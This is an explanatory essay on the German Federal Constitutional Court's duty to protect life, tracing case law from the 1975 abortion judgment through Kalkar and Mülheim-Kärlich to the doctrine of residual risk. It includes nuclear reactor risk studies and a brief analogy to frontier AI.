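# The German constitutional duty to protect life, from Kalkar to Neubauer, and the residual risk of new technologies

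## What is a constitutional duty to protect?

A constitutional duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*) requires the state to protect a person's fundamental rights against harm from third parties or other causes outside the state. In a 1975 judgment on abortion, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (the Court) derived such a duty from the Basic Law, the country's 1949 constitution. People have since invoked it in cases about drunk driving, aircraft noise, chemical weapons depots and nuclear power stations.

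The Court derived the duty to protect life from a few lines of the Basic Law. Article 2(2) begins, in the English version on the legal database Legislationline: "Every person shall have the right to life and physical integrity." That sentence does not mention protection or anyone who might threaten the person's life. The verb "protect" appears in Article 1(1), on human dignity: "To respect and protect it shall be the duty of all state authority." Article 1(3) then binds parliament, government and courts to the fundamental rights as directly applicable law.

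### Defensive rights and duties to protect

A fundamental right works as a defensive right when a person uses it to stop the state itself from interfering. The Federal Constitutional Court gives an example on its website. District authorities revoke a taxi company's licence, and the owner, after suing without success, asks the Court whether the revocation violated the freedom of occupation in Article 12(1). The dispute is between the owner and the state. If the owner wins, the state only has to undo the revocation.

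Someone who invokes a constitutional duty to protect complains that the state has done too little. Gerhardt (2007), in *Problems of Legislative Omission in the Federal Constitutional Court's Case-Law*, a report by one of the Court's judges, lists a 1995 case about the blood-alcohol limit above which the law treats a driver as unfit to drive. The danger in such a case comes from drunk drivers, not officials, and the question is whether the Basic Law obliges the state to set a lower limit. The case involves three parties: the state, the people at risk on the road, and the drivers whose freedom a lower limit would restrict. Gerhardt explains that the Court therefore has to weigh conflicting fundamental rights before it can decide how far a duty to protect goes. Parliament could lower the limit, pay for more roadside checks or raise the penalties, and a judge has no simple way to decide which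 of these the constitution requires.

### The abortion judgment of 1975

In June 1974 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, lifted the punishment for abortions that a physician performed with the woman's consent in the first twelve weeks after conception. The woman had to attend counselling beforehand. A group of 193 members of the Bundestag and five state governments challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 February 1975* (1975) largely upheld their challenge.

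The majority held that the words "every person" in Article 2(2) cover every living human being, including the unborn from about the fourteenth day after conception. It derived the state's duty to protect life directly from that provision, and found further support in Article 1(1), because human life always carries human dignity. It left open whether a foetus holds rights of its own. It could do so because the Court's earlier case law already treated fundamental rights as more than individuals' claims against the state. Under that case law, the rights also form an "objective system of values" that guides legislation, administration and courts in every area of law. If life is such a value, the state has reason to defend it whoever the attacker is, and whether or not the victim could go to court.

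The majority called the resulting duty comprehensive. The state may not itself take life, and it must also shield life from unlawful interference by others, in this case even the mother. The higher an interest ranks in the constitution, the more seriously the state must take its duty to protect it, and life ranks at the top because every other right depends on it.

The judges were more cautious, at least in principle, about the choice of means. Parliament decides which measures are expedient and necessary, and it may prefer counselling and social support to prosecution. But the measures together must give actual protection that matches the importance of the interest. Criminal punishment is the last resort, but parliament must use it where nothing else works. The majority found that counselling would not influence women who had already decided to have an abortion, so the foetus had no protection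 in those cases. The Court therefore struck down the twelve-week rule so far as it exempted abortions from punishment without a reason the constitution recognised as sufficient, such as a risk to the woman's life or severe social hardship.

Two justices, Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck and Helmut Simon, dissented. They wrote that everyone involved agreed that the state must protect life and differed only on how. Their main objection was that the majority had turned a fundamental right meant to keep the state at a distance into a ground for compelling the state to punish, and that the same reasoning could extend to physical integrity, liberty, marriage or the family. They also doubted that a court was equipped to decide how the state should fulfil a duty to protect. Judges have settled criteria, such as proportionality, for defensive rights, but a duty to act can be met in many ways, and choosing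 among them takes compromise and trial and error, which is parliament's work. They would have let the Court intervene only where parliament had completely ignored the constitutional value or had given effect to it in a manifestly defective way.

The majority had a fair reply to the first objection. The state nearly always has to restrict one person to protect another, through civil law as much as criminal law, so the restriction alone cannot show that no duty exists. The objection about competence is harder to dismiss because the judgment contains no general method for telling enough protection from too little. The Court developed its test for a breach only in later decisions.

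### The Schleyer kidnapping

On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a far-left terrorist group, abducted Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' confederation, and murdered the people escorting him. The kidnappers threatened to kill him unless the authorities released eleven named prisoners and let them leave the country. On his father's behalf, Schleyer's son asked the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe for an injunction ordering the federal government, and the four state governments whose prisons held the eleven, to meet the demand.

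The facts strongly supported a duty to protect because the victim was identified, the threat was explicit and the killers had already shown that they meant it. The justices heard the case behind closed doors on 15 October and ruled the next day. They would normally have decided on an injunction by weighing the consequences of granting it against those of refusing it. But a later ruling might have come too late, so they instead considered whether the claim was likely to succeed.

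The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977) describes the duty in the same broad terms the Court used two years earlier. It covers every human life, and every state organ must take it particularly seriously. The Court still rejected the application, because state organs decide for themselves how to protect life effectively. Their choice can narrow to a single measure if nothing else would protect life, but the Court held that this was not such a case.

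The Court reasoned that kidnappings differ too much for anyone to fix the right response in advance or derive one from a fundamental right. The state also owes protection to all citizens as a group, not only to the hostage. And if the constitution fixed the response, terrorists could predict it, and the state would be unable to protect anybody. The Court rejected an argument from equal treatment for the same reasons. The government had released prisoners in 1975 to free the Berlin politician Peter Lorenz, but the right to equality did not oblige it to handle every abduction the same way.

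The government did not give in, and the kidnappers killed Schleyer two days after the ruling. Compared with the abortion judgment, the case makes it difficult to argue that a grave and near-certain threat is enough for the Court to order a particular measure. In the 1975 abortion case, the majority believed that only one kind of measure would close the gap it saw in the protection of life. In 1977, the measure that might have saved Schleyer could have endangered others, and the justices left the decision to the government.

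### How a person enforces the duty

Politicians brought the first case under a procedure that lets governments and a large minority of the Bundestag have a statute reviewed, and the second was an emergency application. Everyone else depends on the ordinary route, the constitutional complaint. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *What is a constitutional complaint?*, any person may lodge one by claiming that an act of public authority has violated their fundamental rights, and the complaint is now based on Article 94(1) no. 4a of the Basic Law.

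The word "act" fits poorly when the state has done nothing, and the Court at first rejected complaints about parliamentary inaction. According to Gerhardt, it reasoned that it is not a legislature and would shift power to itself by declaring parliament's failure to legislate unconstitutional. It then made exceptions where the Basic Law expressly requires parliament to legislate. By 1987, in a case about stored chemical weapons, it had accepted that a breach of the duty to protect also violates the fundamental right of the people in danger, so they can bring a complaint themselves.

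Someone who lives beside an airport and believes that night flights are damaging their health would first ask the responsible authority for a ban, then sue in the administrative courts if it refused. Normally, they can turn to the Federal Constitutional Court only after those remedies have failed. If a lower court concludes that the statute itself protects too little, it must refer the question to the Constitutional Court. The complainant has to show that the danger affects them personally and at present, since German law gives nobody a general right to sue on behalf of the public. They must also explain in some detail why the existing protection fails, but they need not design a better scheme unless they argue that only one particular measure would be enough. A complaint aimed directly at a statute must be filed within a year. If parliament has made no decision at all, there is no deadline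 while the omission lasts.

The proceedings cost nothing, and a complainant needs a lawyer only if there is an oral hearing. The Court can declare an act of public authority unconstitutional, void a statute or send a case back to the lower courts, but it does not award damages. As a rule, a complainant also cannot obtain an order that parliament pass a specific law.

Few complaints succeed. The Federal Constitutional Court says it receives about 6,000 a year. The Bavarian Constitutional Court reports a long-run success rate of about 2.3 per cent for complaints it hears and describes the federal rate as roughly similar.

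It also matters which judges decide. The Court has sixteen justices in two senates of eight, and each senate forms chambers of three. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Reaching a decision*, a short guide to its procedure, sets out the division of labour:

| | Chamber | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Three justices | Eight justices |
| Vote on a constitutional complaint | Unanimous, otherwise the case goes to the senate | Simple majority; on a tie the Court cannot find a violation |
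| When it can uphold a complaint | Only if the complaint is manifestly well-founded and a senate has already settled the decisive issue | Also when the constitutional issue is new |
| Power to void an act of parliament | No | Yes |

Chambers handle about 99 per cent of proceedings, according to the website of the annual German Unity Day celebration. They can refuse to admit a complaint without giving reasons. A chamber order applies settled case law and carries less authority than a senate decision. The difference is easy to miss because several well-known rulings on the duty to protect came from chambers, including those on the alcohol limit and on radiation from a mobile phone mast. The First Senate issued the abortion and Schleyer judgments.

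### Danger, precaution and residual risk

How much the state must do also depends on how likely the harm is, and German law sorts threats into three classes on that basis. In *Staatliche Risikosteuerung und Verfassung*, a 2011 article on how the state manages risk, Heun traces the oldest class to nineteenth-century Prussian police law. A nuclear power station can illustrate all three.

- **Danger** (*Gefahr*) is a situation in which harm is sufficiently likely to occur in the foreseeable future. If a reactor's cooling system is failing, the authorities must avert the harm, by shutting the reactor down if need be.
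- **Precaution** (*Risikovorsorge*) means measures against possible harm that is too uncertain to count as a danger. A containment building around a sound reactor, against an accident that nobody expects, is an example.
- **Residual risk** (*Restrisiko*) is the possibility of harm that remains once the required safeguards are in place. Everyone must legally bear it, including people who live next to the plant.

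Nuclear power was the main reason lawyers added precaution to the older idea of danger. Danger in police law depended on the likelihood of harm, but a reactor accident could be catastrophic and still extremely unlikely. The newer concept of risk multiplies the extent of the harm by its probability. Suppose one installation has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing one person, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100,000. Both have an expected loss of 0.1 deaths a year, but a test based only on probability would pick up the first and could miss the second.

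Heun still draws the line between danger and risk by probability alone. That leaves open the question of when a very small chance of a very large disaster no longer requires precaution and becomes residual risk. The Court took up that question in 1978, in its ruling on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar.

### Why the doctrine comes up for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, so a defensive right against the state is of little use to a citizen who fears them. A duty to protect can still apply, because the Court has already extended it to threats from kidnappers and private operators of power stations, and nothing in its 1975 reasoning limits the duty to a particular source of harm. The feared accidents also resemble those that first led lawyers to precaution. Some researchers and developers warn of deaths on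 a vast scale, others think this very unlikely, and there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate the odds. Heun named nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as the main fields of precaution, and adding AI is an argument by analogy. The comparison with reactors is loose in at least one respect, since engineers can describe most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model.

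## What did the Kalkar ruling say about residual risk?

On 8 August 1978 the Second Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court held unanimously that the state may license a nuclear power station even though nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty. Citizens have to bear the residual risk, but the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still where the consequences would be graver. The ruling (2 BvL 8/77, BVerfGE 49, 89) is usually called Kalkar, after the town on the Lower Rhine where the reactor stood.

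### The breeder reactor and the farmer

A fast breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The design for Kalkar, the SNR 300, had a core of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide inside a shell of uranium-238, some of which would turn into plutonium during operation. Liquid sodium would carry the heat away, and the station would generate 300 megawatts. Supporters valued breeders because they hardly depend on scarce natural uranium. But their fuel supply depends on plutonium, which is toxic, can be used in bombs and has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

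*【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), a complete Chinese translation of the German Federal Constitutional Court's ruling hosted by Taiwan's Constitutional Court, describes how the dispute began. Two ministries of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first partial licence on 18 December 1972. A farmer who lived a kilometre from the site sued in February 1973 to have it annulled. He lost in the administrative court in Düsseldorf that October and appealed to the state's Higher Administrative Court in Münster.

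Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 was the legal basis for the licence. Under section 7(2), an operator had to be reliable, employ competent staff, cover its liability for damage and guard the plant against sabotage. The most important condition, number 3, required the operator to take the precautions against damage that "the state of science and technology" demanded. The Act did not specify those precautions or how much risk could remain.

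On 18 August 1977 the Münster court stayed the appeal and referred section 7 to the Constitutional Court, because it considered the section unconstitutional so far as it allowed breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), an abstract, lists the court's three grounds as the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. The court worried that breeders would commit the country to a course it could not easily leave. The first breeder core needs plutonium from ordinary reactors, which requires reprocessing spent fuel and stockpiling the plutonium. If reprocessing later broke down, large amounts of plutonium would need storage for longer than any institution has existed. The judges thought that only parliament could take responsibility for such a step, and that a 1959 clause about the state of science and technology was too vague to count as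 parliament's decision.

The referral unsettled the federal government. According to the Bundestag paper *Drucksache 8/1940*, the government was examining an amendment to remove the legal uncertainty by limiting breeder reactors to demonstration and prototype plants.

Before the Constitutional Court, the farmer argued that an accident at the SNR 300 could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer and 10,000 of bone cancer through inhaled plutonium alone. He also complained that the Act did not specify whether the required precautions depended on the probability of an accident or on its consequences, which left officials to decide how far to protect people's lives. He added that the legislator had to prefer a less dangerous source of electricity if one was available. The federal government replied that breeders differed from existing reactors only in degree and that terrorists had practically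 no chance of building a bomb from their fuel. A senate of the Federal Administrative Court, which the justices had consulted, suggested that the statute could stand. If the dangers proved real and uncontrollable, the authority could conclude that the necessary precautions were impossible and refuse the licence.

### Parliament's decision and the duty to re-examine it

The German Federal Constitutional Court first held that parliament has no general priority over the other branches of government, but must itself take the essential decisions in areas that deeply affect fundamental rights. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), an English excerpt of the ruling from a casebook by the legal scholar Donald Kommers, may mislead readers on this point, because it says parliament does have the general priority that the ruling's first headnote denies.

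Whether to allow nuclear power is an essential decision because it widely affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. The Court found that parliament had made this decision in 1959 and that it covered breeder reactors. The Act lists plutonium-239 as a nuclear fuel, and the official explanation of section 7 mentions reactors that produce it. Parliament did not also have to state in the Act that it accepted every consequence the Münster court feared. The Court compared this to road traffic law, which is not unconstitutional merely because parliament never declared that it accepts the risks of driving.

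Parliament's 1959 decision was not final, however. If new developments that parliament could not foresee cast serious doubt on the basis of that decision, the constitution may oblige it to examine whether the decision can still stand. The Court did not think that point had come. Kalkar was a prototype, and the government did not expect to decide on large-scale use of breeders before the 1990s. The amount of plutonium was not exceptional either. The core would hold about 900 kilograms. A third of its fuel elements would be replaced each year, and these would contain about as much plutonium as the annual spent fuel of two large conventional reactors.

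Nobody could yet know whether breeder reactors would do good or harm. The German Federal Constitutional Court wrote that parliament and government bear the political responsibility in such a situation, and that judges should not substitute their own assessment because they have no legal standards for making one. All state organs must still make every effort to recognise possible dangers early and counter them by constitutional means. If signs emerge that the feared dangers have some probability, the legislature may have to act again.

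The duty to re-examine benefits people at risk because it makes an old authorisation provisional. Its weakness is that the political branches are the first to judge whether there are signs that call for a review. The Court set no timetable for reviews and did not specify how much evidence would require one.

Opponents of nuclear power tried to use the idea a decade later. Wagner's *Verfassungswidrige Plutoniumnutzung* (1989) describes how the government of Hesse in 1987 and the Social Democrats in the Bundestag in 1988 asked the Court to declare the use of plutonium for energy unconstitutional. The Social Democrats argued that the expectations behind the amended Act had proved fundamentally wrong and that no public interest justified the danger any longer. Wagner, who wrote for the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre and so was hardly neutral, answered that 30 to 40 per cent of the energy in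 a conventional reactor comes from splitting plutonium, so anyone who accepted those reactors had to accept plutonium. He added that if there were good reasons to treat plutonium differently, parliament should decide whether to act on them. The Kalkar ruling gives some support to both sides, because it recognises that new facts can undermine the basis of a statute but leaves the first assessment of those facts to political institutions.

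### Dynamic protection

The Münster court had complained that the statute was vague, so the justices had to explain why a law on reactor safety should use such open terms. They compared three formulas that German safety law uses to tie legal requirements to technical knowledge.

| Formula | What the authority has to establish | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | The prevailing view among practitioners | Easy to apply, but always behind new developments |
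| State of technology | What is necessary and feasible at the front of technical development | More up to date, but officials must enter disputes between engineers |
| State of science and technology | Which precautions the latest scientific knowledge requires | If engineers cannot yet provide them, the authority must refuse the licence |

The Atomic Energy Act uses the strictest of these formulas. An operator cannot excuse a missing safeguard by showing that nobody knows how to build it. The drawback is that officials, and then judges, have to take a position when experts disagree.

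Under an open formula, the required precautions change as knowledge advances, without an amendment to the statute. The German Federal Constitutional Court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". A detailed safety rule from 1959 would have protected people only as well as engineers in 1959 knew how, and the Court called such rigid rules "regression at the expense of safety". It accepted some legal uncertainty because the alternatives, an impractical statute or none at all, would protect people less.

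This reasoning depends heavily on the authority doing its job properly. The Court therefore required officials to take account of all scientifically and technically tenable findings and not to act arbitrarily. Both requirements help people living near a plant, since an authority cannot adopt the majority opinion and ignore a respectable minority. But much of the power to decide what is safe enough still shifts from parliament to the executive, which is what the farmer had objected to. The Court accepted this shift because an agency can revise its assessment faster than a legislature can.

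### Residual damage and residual risk

The Court then distinguished residual damage from residual risk. The Act does not permit any residual damage that would count as a violation of the right to life and physical integrity. If the authority expects the construction or operation of a plant to cause such damage, it must refuse the licence. The Act does permit residual risk, because it allows a licence even where nobody can completely rule out future damage.

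The Court took a strict position on damage partly because Article 19(1) of the Basic Law requires a statute that restricts a fundamental right to name that right. Section 7 names none, so the Court could not read it as permission to harm people's health. Section 12 of the Act, by contrast, did restrict the right to physical integrity and named that right.

The distinction is clear for a single plant but harder to maintain across many. If 20 reactors each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident over 40 years is about 0.8 per cent. With enough plants and enough time, an accident somewhere becomes likely, even though each plant was licensed on the basis that an accident there was only a remote possibility. The Court assessed the licensing rule plant by plant and did not discuss how risks add up.

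The justices inferred from the protective purpose of the Act that the remaining probability of damage must be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the type of damage and its consequences would be. Ernst Benda, the Court's president at the time, explained in a lecture in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981) that lawyers had already developed this "the more, the less" formula for danger in police law. The formula was even more necessary in nuclear safety law, because everyday experience is no guide to accidents that have never happened, so engineers have to extrapolate their probabilities.

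Under the rule, the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the potential harm grows, but the Court did not specify how quickly. Suppose an authority tolerates an accident that would kill ten people if its annual probability is no higher than one in a thousand. The expected loss is then at most 0.01 deaths a year. To keep the same limit for an accident that would kill 10,000 people, the authority would have to require an annual probability of at most one in a million. An authority that considers mass death worse than the same number of separate deaths would require an even lower probability. The Court's wording allows both approaches.

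The farmer had wanted parliament to fix the limit of acceptable risk, but the Court also held that the constitution does not require a statute to list every type of risk, the method for assessing it or a fixed tolerance value. Risk depends on many interacting factors, from the strength of materials to the behaviour of staff, and their relative importance changes as safety systems improve. Parliament may put particular values into law, such as limits on radiation exposure, but the Court thought that a duty to fix all of them would weaken the protection.

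### The threshold of practical reason

After dealing mostly with the division of work between parliament and the executive, the Court turned to the duty to protect. Fundamental rights also oblige the state to shape its laws so that the danger of a violation does not arise. Whether, when and how the law must respond depends on the nature, closeness and extent of the possible danger, the type and rank of the interest at stake, and existing rules.

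The possible consequences of nuclear power are so serious that even a remote probability of them triggers the state's duty to protect life. The farmer therefore did not have to show that an accident was likely. Although the duty applied, the Court found that the state had not breached it.

The court reasoned from the limits of empirical knowledge. People estimate future damage largely from how often similar events happened in the past, and where they lack experience, they rely on simulations. Either way, their knowledge is an approximation that new experience can correct, even when it takes the form of a scientific law. A legislator who had to exclude every danger with absolute certainty could therefore permit hardly any technology. Demanding such certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge.

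The constitution requires an estimate of risk based on "practical reason" (*praktische Vernunft*). The Court found that the Atomic Energy Act met this standard because it allows a licence only if, according to the state of science and technology, damage to life, health and property is practically excluded. The Court described uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason as inescapable (*unentrinnbar*) and held that all citizens must bear them as *sozialadäquate Lasten*, burdens that are normal and acceptable in a society. Later courts and writers rely on this passage when they discuss residual risk, but the Kommers excerpt ends before it.

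The argument is convincing against a demand for zero risk, which no reactor, dam or vaccine could meet. It is less convincing as a reason why people must accept the risk of a particular machine. Uncertainty about technology in general is inescapable, but the state could have spared the farmer the uncertainty about the SNR 300 by refusing to license it. The Court did not separately answer his argument that safer ways of producing electricity existed. It seems to have regarded the choice between energy sources as part of the basic decision that belongs to parliament.

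The threshold limits what a citizen can demand from the state. The state may accept the residual risk beyond it, but does not have to. The same ruling leaves the decision for or against nuclear power to the legislature, and it upholds a clause that lets the authority refuse a licence even to an applicant who meets all the listed conditions. The Court approved this discretion because the technology was new and unforeseen special circumstances might arise. Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a leaflet from a pro-nuclear association, reads too much into the passage when it quotes it under the headline that Germany may not arbitrarily ban nuclear power.

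### What the Court left open

The case concerned a statute, so the justices left it to the administrative courts to decide whether the SNR 300 was safe and whether its first licence was lawful. The ruling sets no acceptable probability of an accident or number of deaths. It also leaves open the exact meaning of precaution, danger and residual risk, because the Court considered the Act constitutional under any definition of these terms. In the lecture, Benda remarked that the ruling had done little to clarify the terminology and was probably not intended to.

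Benda, who sat in the First Senate and had not taken part in the decision, also acknowledged that the Kalkar ruling expressly left open where the state's duty to protect ends. The ruling showed that some residual risk is unavoidable, but in 1981 the boundary was still extremely controversial in nuclear law. As he summed it up, citizens are entitled to have risks minimised but have no fundamental right to a life free of risk.

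The tolerated probability falls as the possible harm grows, with no obvious limit except the point at which practical reason allows further doubts to be ignored. The Court did not say whether this threshold is the same for every kind of harm, and the answer affects how the whole doctrine works. If the threshold is fixed, a sufficiently remote catastrophe is residual risk however many people it would kill. If it moves with the scale of the harm, a doubt that can be ignored for a factory fire could still require precautions when the survival of a region is at stake. The phrase "practically excluded" is compatible with both readings. The question became more pressing when a complainant later asked the Court to stop a particle collider that she feared would destroy the Earth.

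The justices also left open how closely judges should check an authority's scientific assessment. They raised the possibility that courts should ask only whether the assessment falls within the range of views that the uncertain evidence allows. The Federal Administrative Court relied on Kalkar when it took up this question in its 1985 ruling on the Wyhl reactor, according to a 2008 court letter reproduced in IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a pleading in a lawsuit over the Biblis nuclear power station.

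The risk to later generations is a further difficulty. Benda cited the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann's argument that the state may not allow greater dangers to their fundamental rights than it could lawfully impose on people now living and their immediate successors. In the Kalkar ruling, the court referred to burdens that all citizens must bear, but plutonium has such a long half-life that people born in a thousand years will bear the risk of its storage without having had the electricity. Benda thought, cautiously, that an estimate of residual risk should not entirely neglect them.

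### Mülheim-Kärlich and the state's share of responsibility

In an order of 20 December 1979 (BVerfGE 53, 30), sixteen months after Kalkar, the First Senate decided a constitutional complaint about a nuclear power station at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz. A resident objected that the licensing authority had misapplied the rules by letting the builders depart from the original plans without the required public participation.

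The complaint failed, but the Court took a new view of the state's responsibility for private technology it licenses. An operator needs a permit to build a reactor, and by granting it the state takes on its "own shared responsibility" (*eigene Mitverantwortung*) for the possible danger. The Court concluded that it should review such a permit no less strictly than a law by which the state itself interferes with a right. This brings the duty to protect closer to a defensive right, even though the operator remains the source of the danger.

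Wagner found the phrase misleading. He pointed out that parliament could have reserved nuclear power to the state and granted concessions, but had decided against it. Under the Act, private operators exercise their own freedom once the authority has checked the legal conditions. This is a good argument against holding the state responsible for everything an operator does. But it does not rule out shared responsibility, because the neighbours would not face the risk if the authority had withheld the permit.

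Wagner preferred the part of the order that deals with Article 74 of the Basic Law. This article lists subjects on which the federation may legislate, including the production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Court inferred that the constitution approves of nuclear power in principle, so nobody can use its other provisions to challenge nuclear power as such. Technologies that the Basic Law does not mention lack this support.

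Mülheim-Kärlich matters in practice for what it held about procedure. Neighbours can seldom prove that a reactor is too dangerous, particularly when no court has defined how much danger is acceptable, but they can more easily prove that an authority skipped a hearing. According to Benda, the majority held that an authority can violate the right to life and health by disregarding procedural rules that the state enacted to fulfil its duty to protect. Not every procedural mistake violates that right.

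Justices Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner agreed with this last qualification but dissented because they wanted courts to give the procedural rules more weight. They described licensing as a "communication process" that can prevent a confrontation between people's conflicting rights. Simon had also dissented in the abortion case of 1975, where he warned against using a duty to protect to compel punishment. His position in 1979 is consistent with that warning, because participation in a licensing procedure protects people without requiring judges to choose the outcome. Benda worried that some of the dissent's wording might be misunderstood, and he agreed with critics who wanted participation to stay tied to the danger that justifies it.

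### The end of the Kalkar reactor

The ruling allowed construction to continue, but it did not end the political dispute. On 14 December 1978 the Bundestag debated the SNR 300 again, together with a motion by the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats for a commission of inquiry, according to the agenda of the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978). The company behind the project had told the Constitutional Court that the reactor had cost about 1.2 billion marks so far, needed another 1.7 billion, and would be ready at the end of 1983.

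The Kalkar reactor was finished in 1985. By then the Social Democrats, who governed North Rhine-Westphalia, were turning away from nuclear energy, and after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 the state and the federal government fought over the remaining licences. The conflict brought Kalkar back to the Constitutional Court in 1990, in a case that the legal database Quimbee summarises as *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*. The Court held that the federal government could instruct the state in the licensing procedure, but the reactor still did not receive permission to start.

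Marth, a member of the project, reports in his history *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (1992) that the reactor's backers gave up in March 1991 for political reasons. He blamed the lack of agreement between the main parties and called the completed plant an investment ruin. The SNR 300 never operated, so the risk estimates that the two sides had disputed since 1973 were never tested in practice.

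## How have German courts separated residual risk from risk the state must prevent?

German courts have never set a probability below which a risk counts as residual. The Kalkar ruling gave them the standard of practical reason, and since then they have mostly ruled on who may assess a risk and how thoroughly. But they have also moved the boundary by extending precaution to dangers that scientists can only suspect, and by refusing to treat terrorist attacks on nuclear waste as a risk that neighbours must bear.

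### Engineering judgement, calculation and unknown risks

Engineers traditionally design a plant to withstand a chosen set of accidents. They chose a single one for early reactors, the "largest assumable accident", and a range for later ones. The applicant has to show that the plant can control each of these design-basis accidents without exceeding the radiation limits. In practice, anything worse is treated as residual risk.

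This method requires no estimate of probability, but it depends on experts choosing the right accidents. The German Risk Study on nuclear power stations, which the reactor safety company GRS presented in 1979, showed how that choice can go wrong. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into the Kalkar reactor, explains that the possibility of a large break in a main coolant pipe had shaped the design of German plants. The study found that human error in dealing with small leaks contributed more to the frequency of core melts than large breaks did.

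The Risk Study relied on calculated probability. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that together would disable a safety system. They use the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches to calculate how often the system would fail, then how often an accident would follow and how many people it would kill. They can compare the result with a numerical limit, and by 1982 experts in the United States, France, Britain, Canada and Argentina had proposed such limits.

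However, the analysis still depended on judgement at several points. Few reactor components had failed often enough to provide good statistics, so analysts borrowed failure rates from other industries. To account for common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several backup systems at once, they assumed that these made up a certain fraction of all individual failures. They also left out the most improbable sequences of events, since nobody can analyse every conceivable one. The inquiry's majority conceded that this cut-off is subjective and that nobody can prove it correct. The minority agreed and concluded that politicians should set it.

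Under a stricter approach, the state must require safeguards against every recognised risk, and only unrecognised risks are residual. Lawrence (1989), in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, a dissertation on the residual risk of nuclear power, lists this approach alongside practical reason. It fits part of the Kalkar reasoning fairly well, because the Court justified residual risk by the limits of human knowledge, which excuse only unknown dangers. But a meteorite strike on a reactor is also a recognised risk, so under this rule even a very remote disaster would block a licence once someone had described it. The rule would also discourage operators from looking for new risks.

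### Breuer's account of practical reason

The legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer developed the standard of practical reason in a 1978 article on nuclear law. In his account, an accident counts as residual risk if the leading scientists and engineers regard it as practically excluded.

Breuer also took cost into account, as the lecture by the Court's then president in Benda and colleagues explains. The operator must avert a danger whatever it costs. Precaution against less likely harm is required only if it is technically feasible and economically reasonable, and people have to bear the remaining risk without further safeguards. Suppose an extra barrier would cost a billion marks and halve the probability of an accident from one in a million a year to one in two million. The operator must build it if the accident counts as a danger, but if the accident calls only for precaution, the authority may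 decide that the gain does not justify the expense.

The Kalkar ruling did not mention costs and did not accept technical infeasibility as an excuse. Benda considered Breuer's approach constitutionally defensible because it balances the rights of neighbours against those of operators, but he made it a condition that expense and feasibility must not decide whether a safeguard is scientifically necessary. In his view, the authority must first judge the probability of harm, and it may stop requiring further safeguards only where residual risk begins. He also admitted that practical reason cannot reliably mark that point, because applying it involves a value judgement.

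### Did anyone agree to bear the remainder?

The Court described residual risk as a normal and acceptable burden in a society, which suggests that society had accepted it, although the farmer at Kalkar had not. Lawrence objects that this description gives only the result of a value judgement, without explaining how the burden fits into the limits that the Basic Law allows on fundamental rights.

In *Die staatliche Verantwortung für die Risiken der Technik*, a study of the state's responsibility for technical risks, Murswiek (1985) treats the burden of residual risk as a general duty to bear risk and asks why such a duty is necessary. When the state authorises one person to impair another's rights, it obliges the other to put up with the impairment. On this view, the state imposed the residual risk on citizens without their agreement and owes them a justification.

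One argument for exposing people to residual risk without their individual consent is that parliament agreed on their behalf in 1959, and that no society could function if each member could veto every small risk. Motorists also endanger pedestrians without asking them, but most motorists are pedestrians too, so the risks and benefits of traffic are at least roughly mutual. Someone who lives beside a reactor bears more of the risk than a customer 200 kilometres away who uses the same electricity. A vote in parliament shows that the decision was democratic, but not that the person living beside the reactor consented to the risk.

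Murswiek also points out that accepting a risk can narrow later choices. The Münster court had feared that an economy based on plutonium would require surveillance on a scale incompatible with civil liberties. The Constitutional Court replied that section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act did not authorise such measures. Murswiek calls this reply dangerously naive if it was meant as a guarantee. If the fears were justified, he argues, the state could hardly protect people from stolen plutonium without such surveillance, and it would have to create the missing powers. He does not conclude that the state must avoid every such risk, because avoiding one often means accepting another.

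### What the reactor risk studies found

The Bundestag had reserved the right to decide again before the Kalkar breeder reactor, the SNR 300, started up. Its inquiry commission, with seven members of parliament and nine outside experts, had to establish whether the reactor was at least as safe as a modern pressurised water reactor. It compared the reactor with Biblis B, the plant on which the German Risk Study was based. Two groups analysed the breeder, GRS under Adolf Birkhofer and the Forschungsgruppe Schneller Brüter (FGSB), a group of critics under the physicist Jochen Benecke.

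| Reactor and study | Accident | Frequency per reactor and year | Early deaths, worst case | Later deaths, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water reactor, German Risk Study | Core melt with steam explosion | 2 in a million | 14,500 | 100,000 |
| SNR 300, GRS | Destruction of the core | 2 in a million | None | 14,000 or 35,000, depending on the type of plutonium |
| SNR 300, FGSB | Destruction of the core | About 1 in 100,000 | 1,400 | 2.7 million |

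The first row covers only the worst kind of accident at a pressurised water reactor. The Risk Study put the frequency of all core melts at about nine in 100,000 a year. In a second phase, published in 1989, GRS estimated about three in 100,000 a year for accidents that the safety systems could not control, and fewer than four in a million a year for core melts when it took the staff's emergency measures into account.

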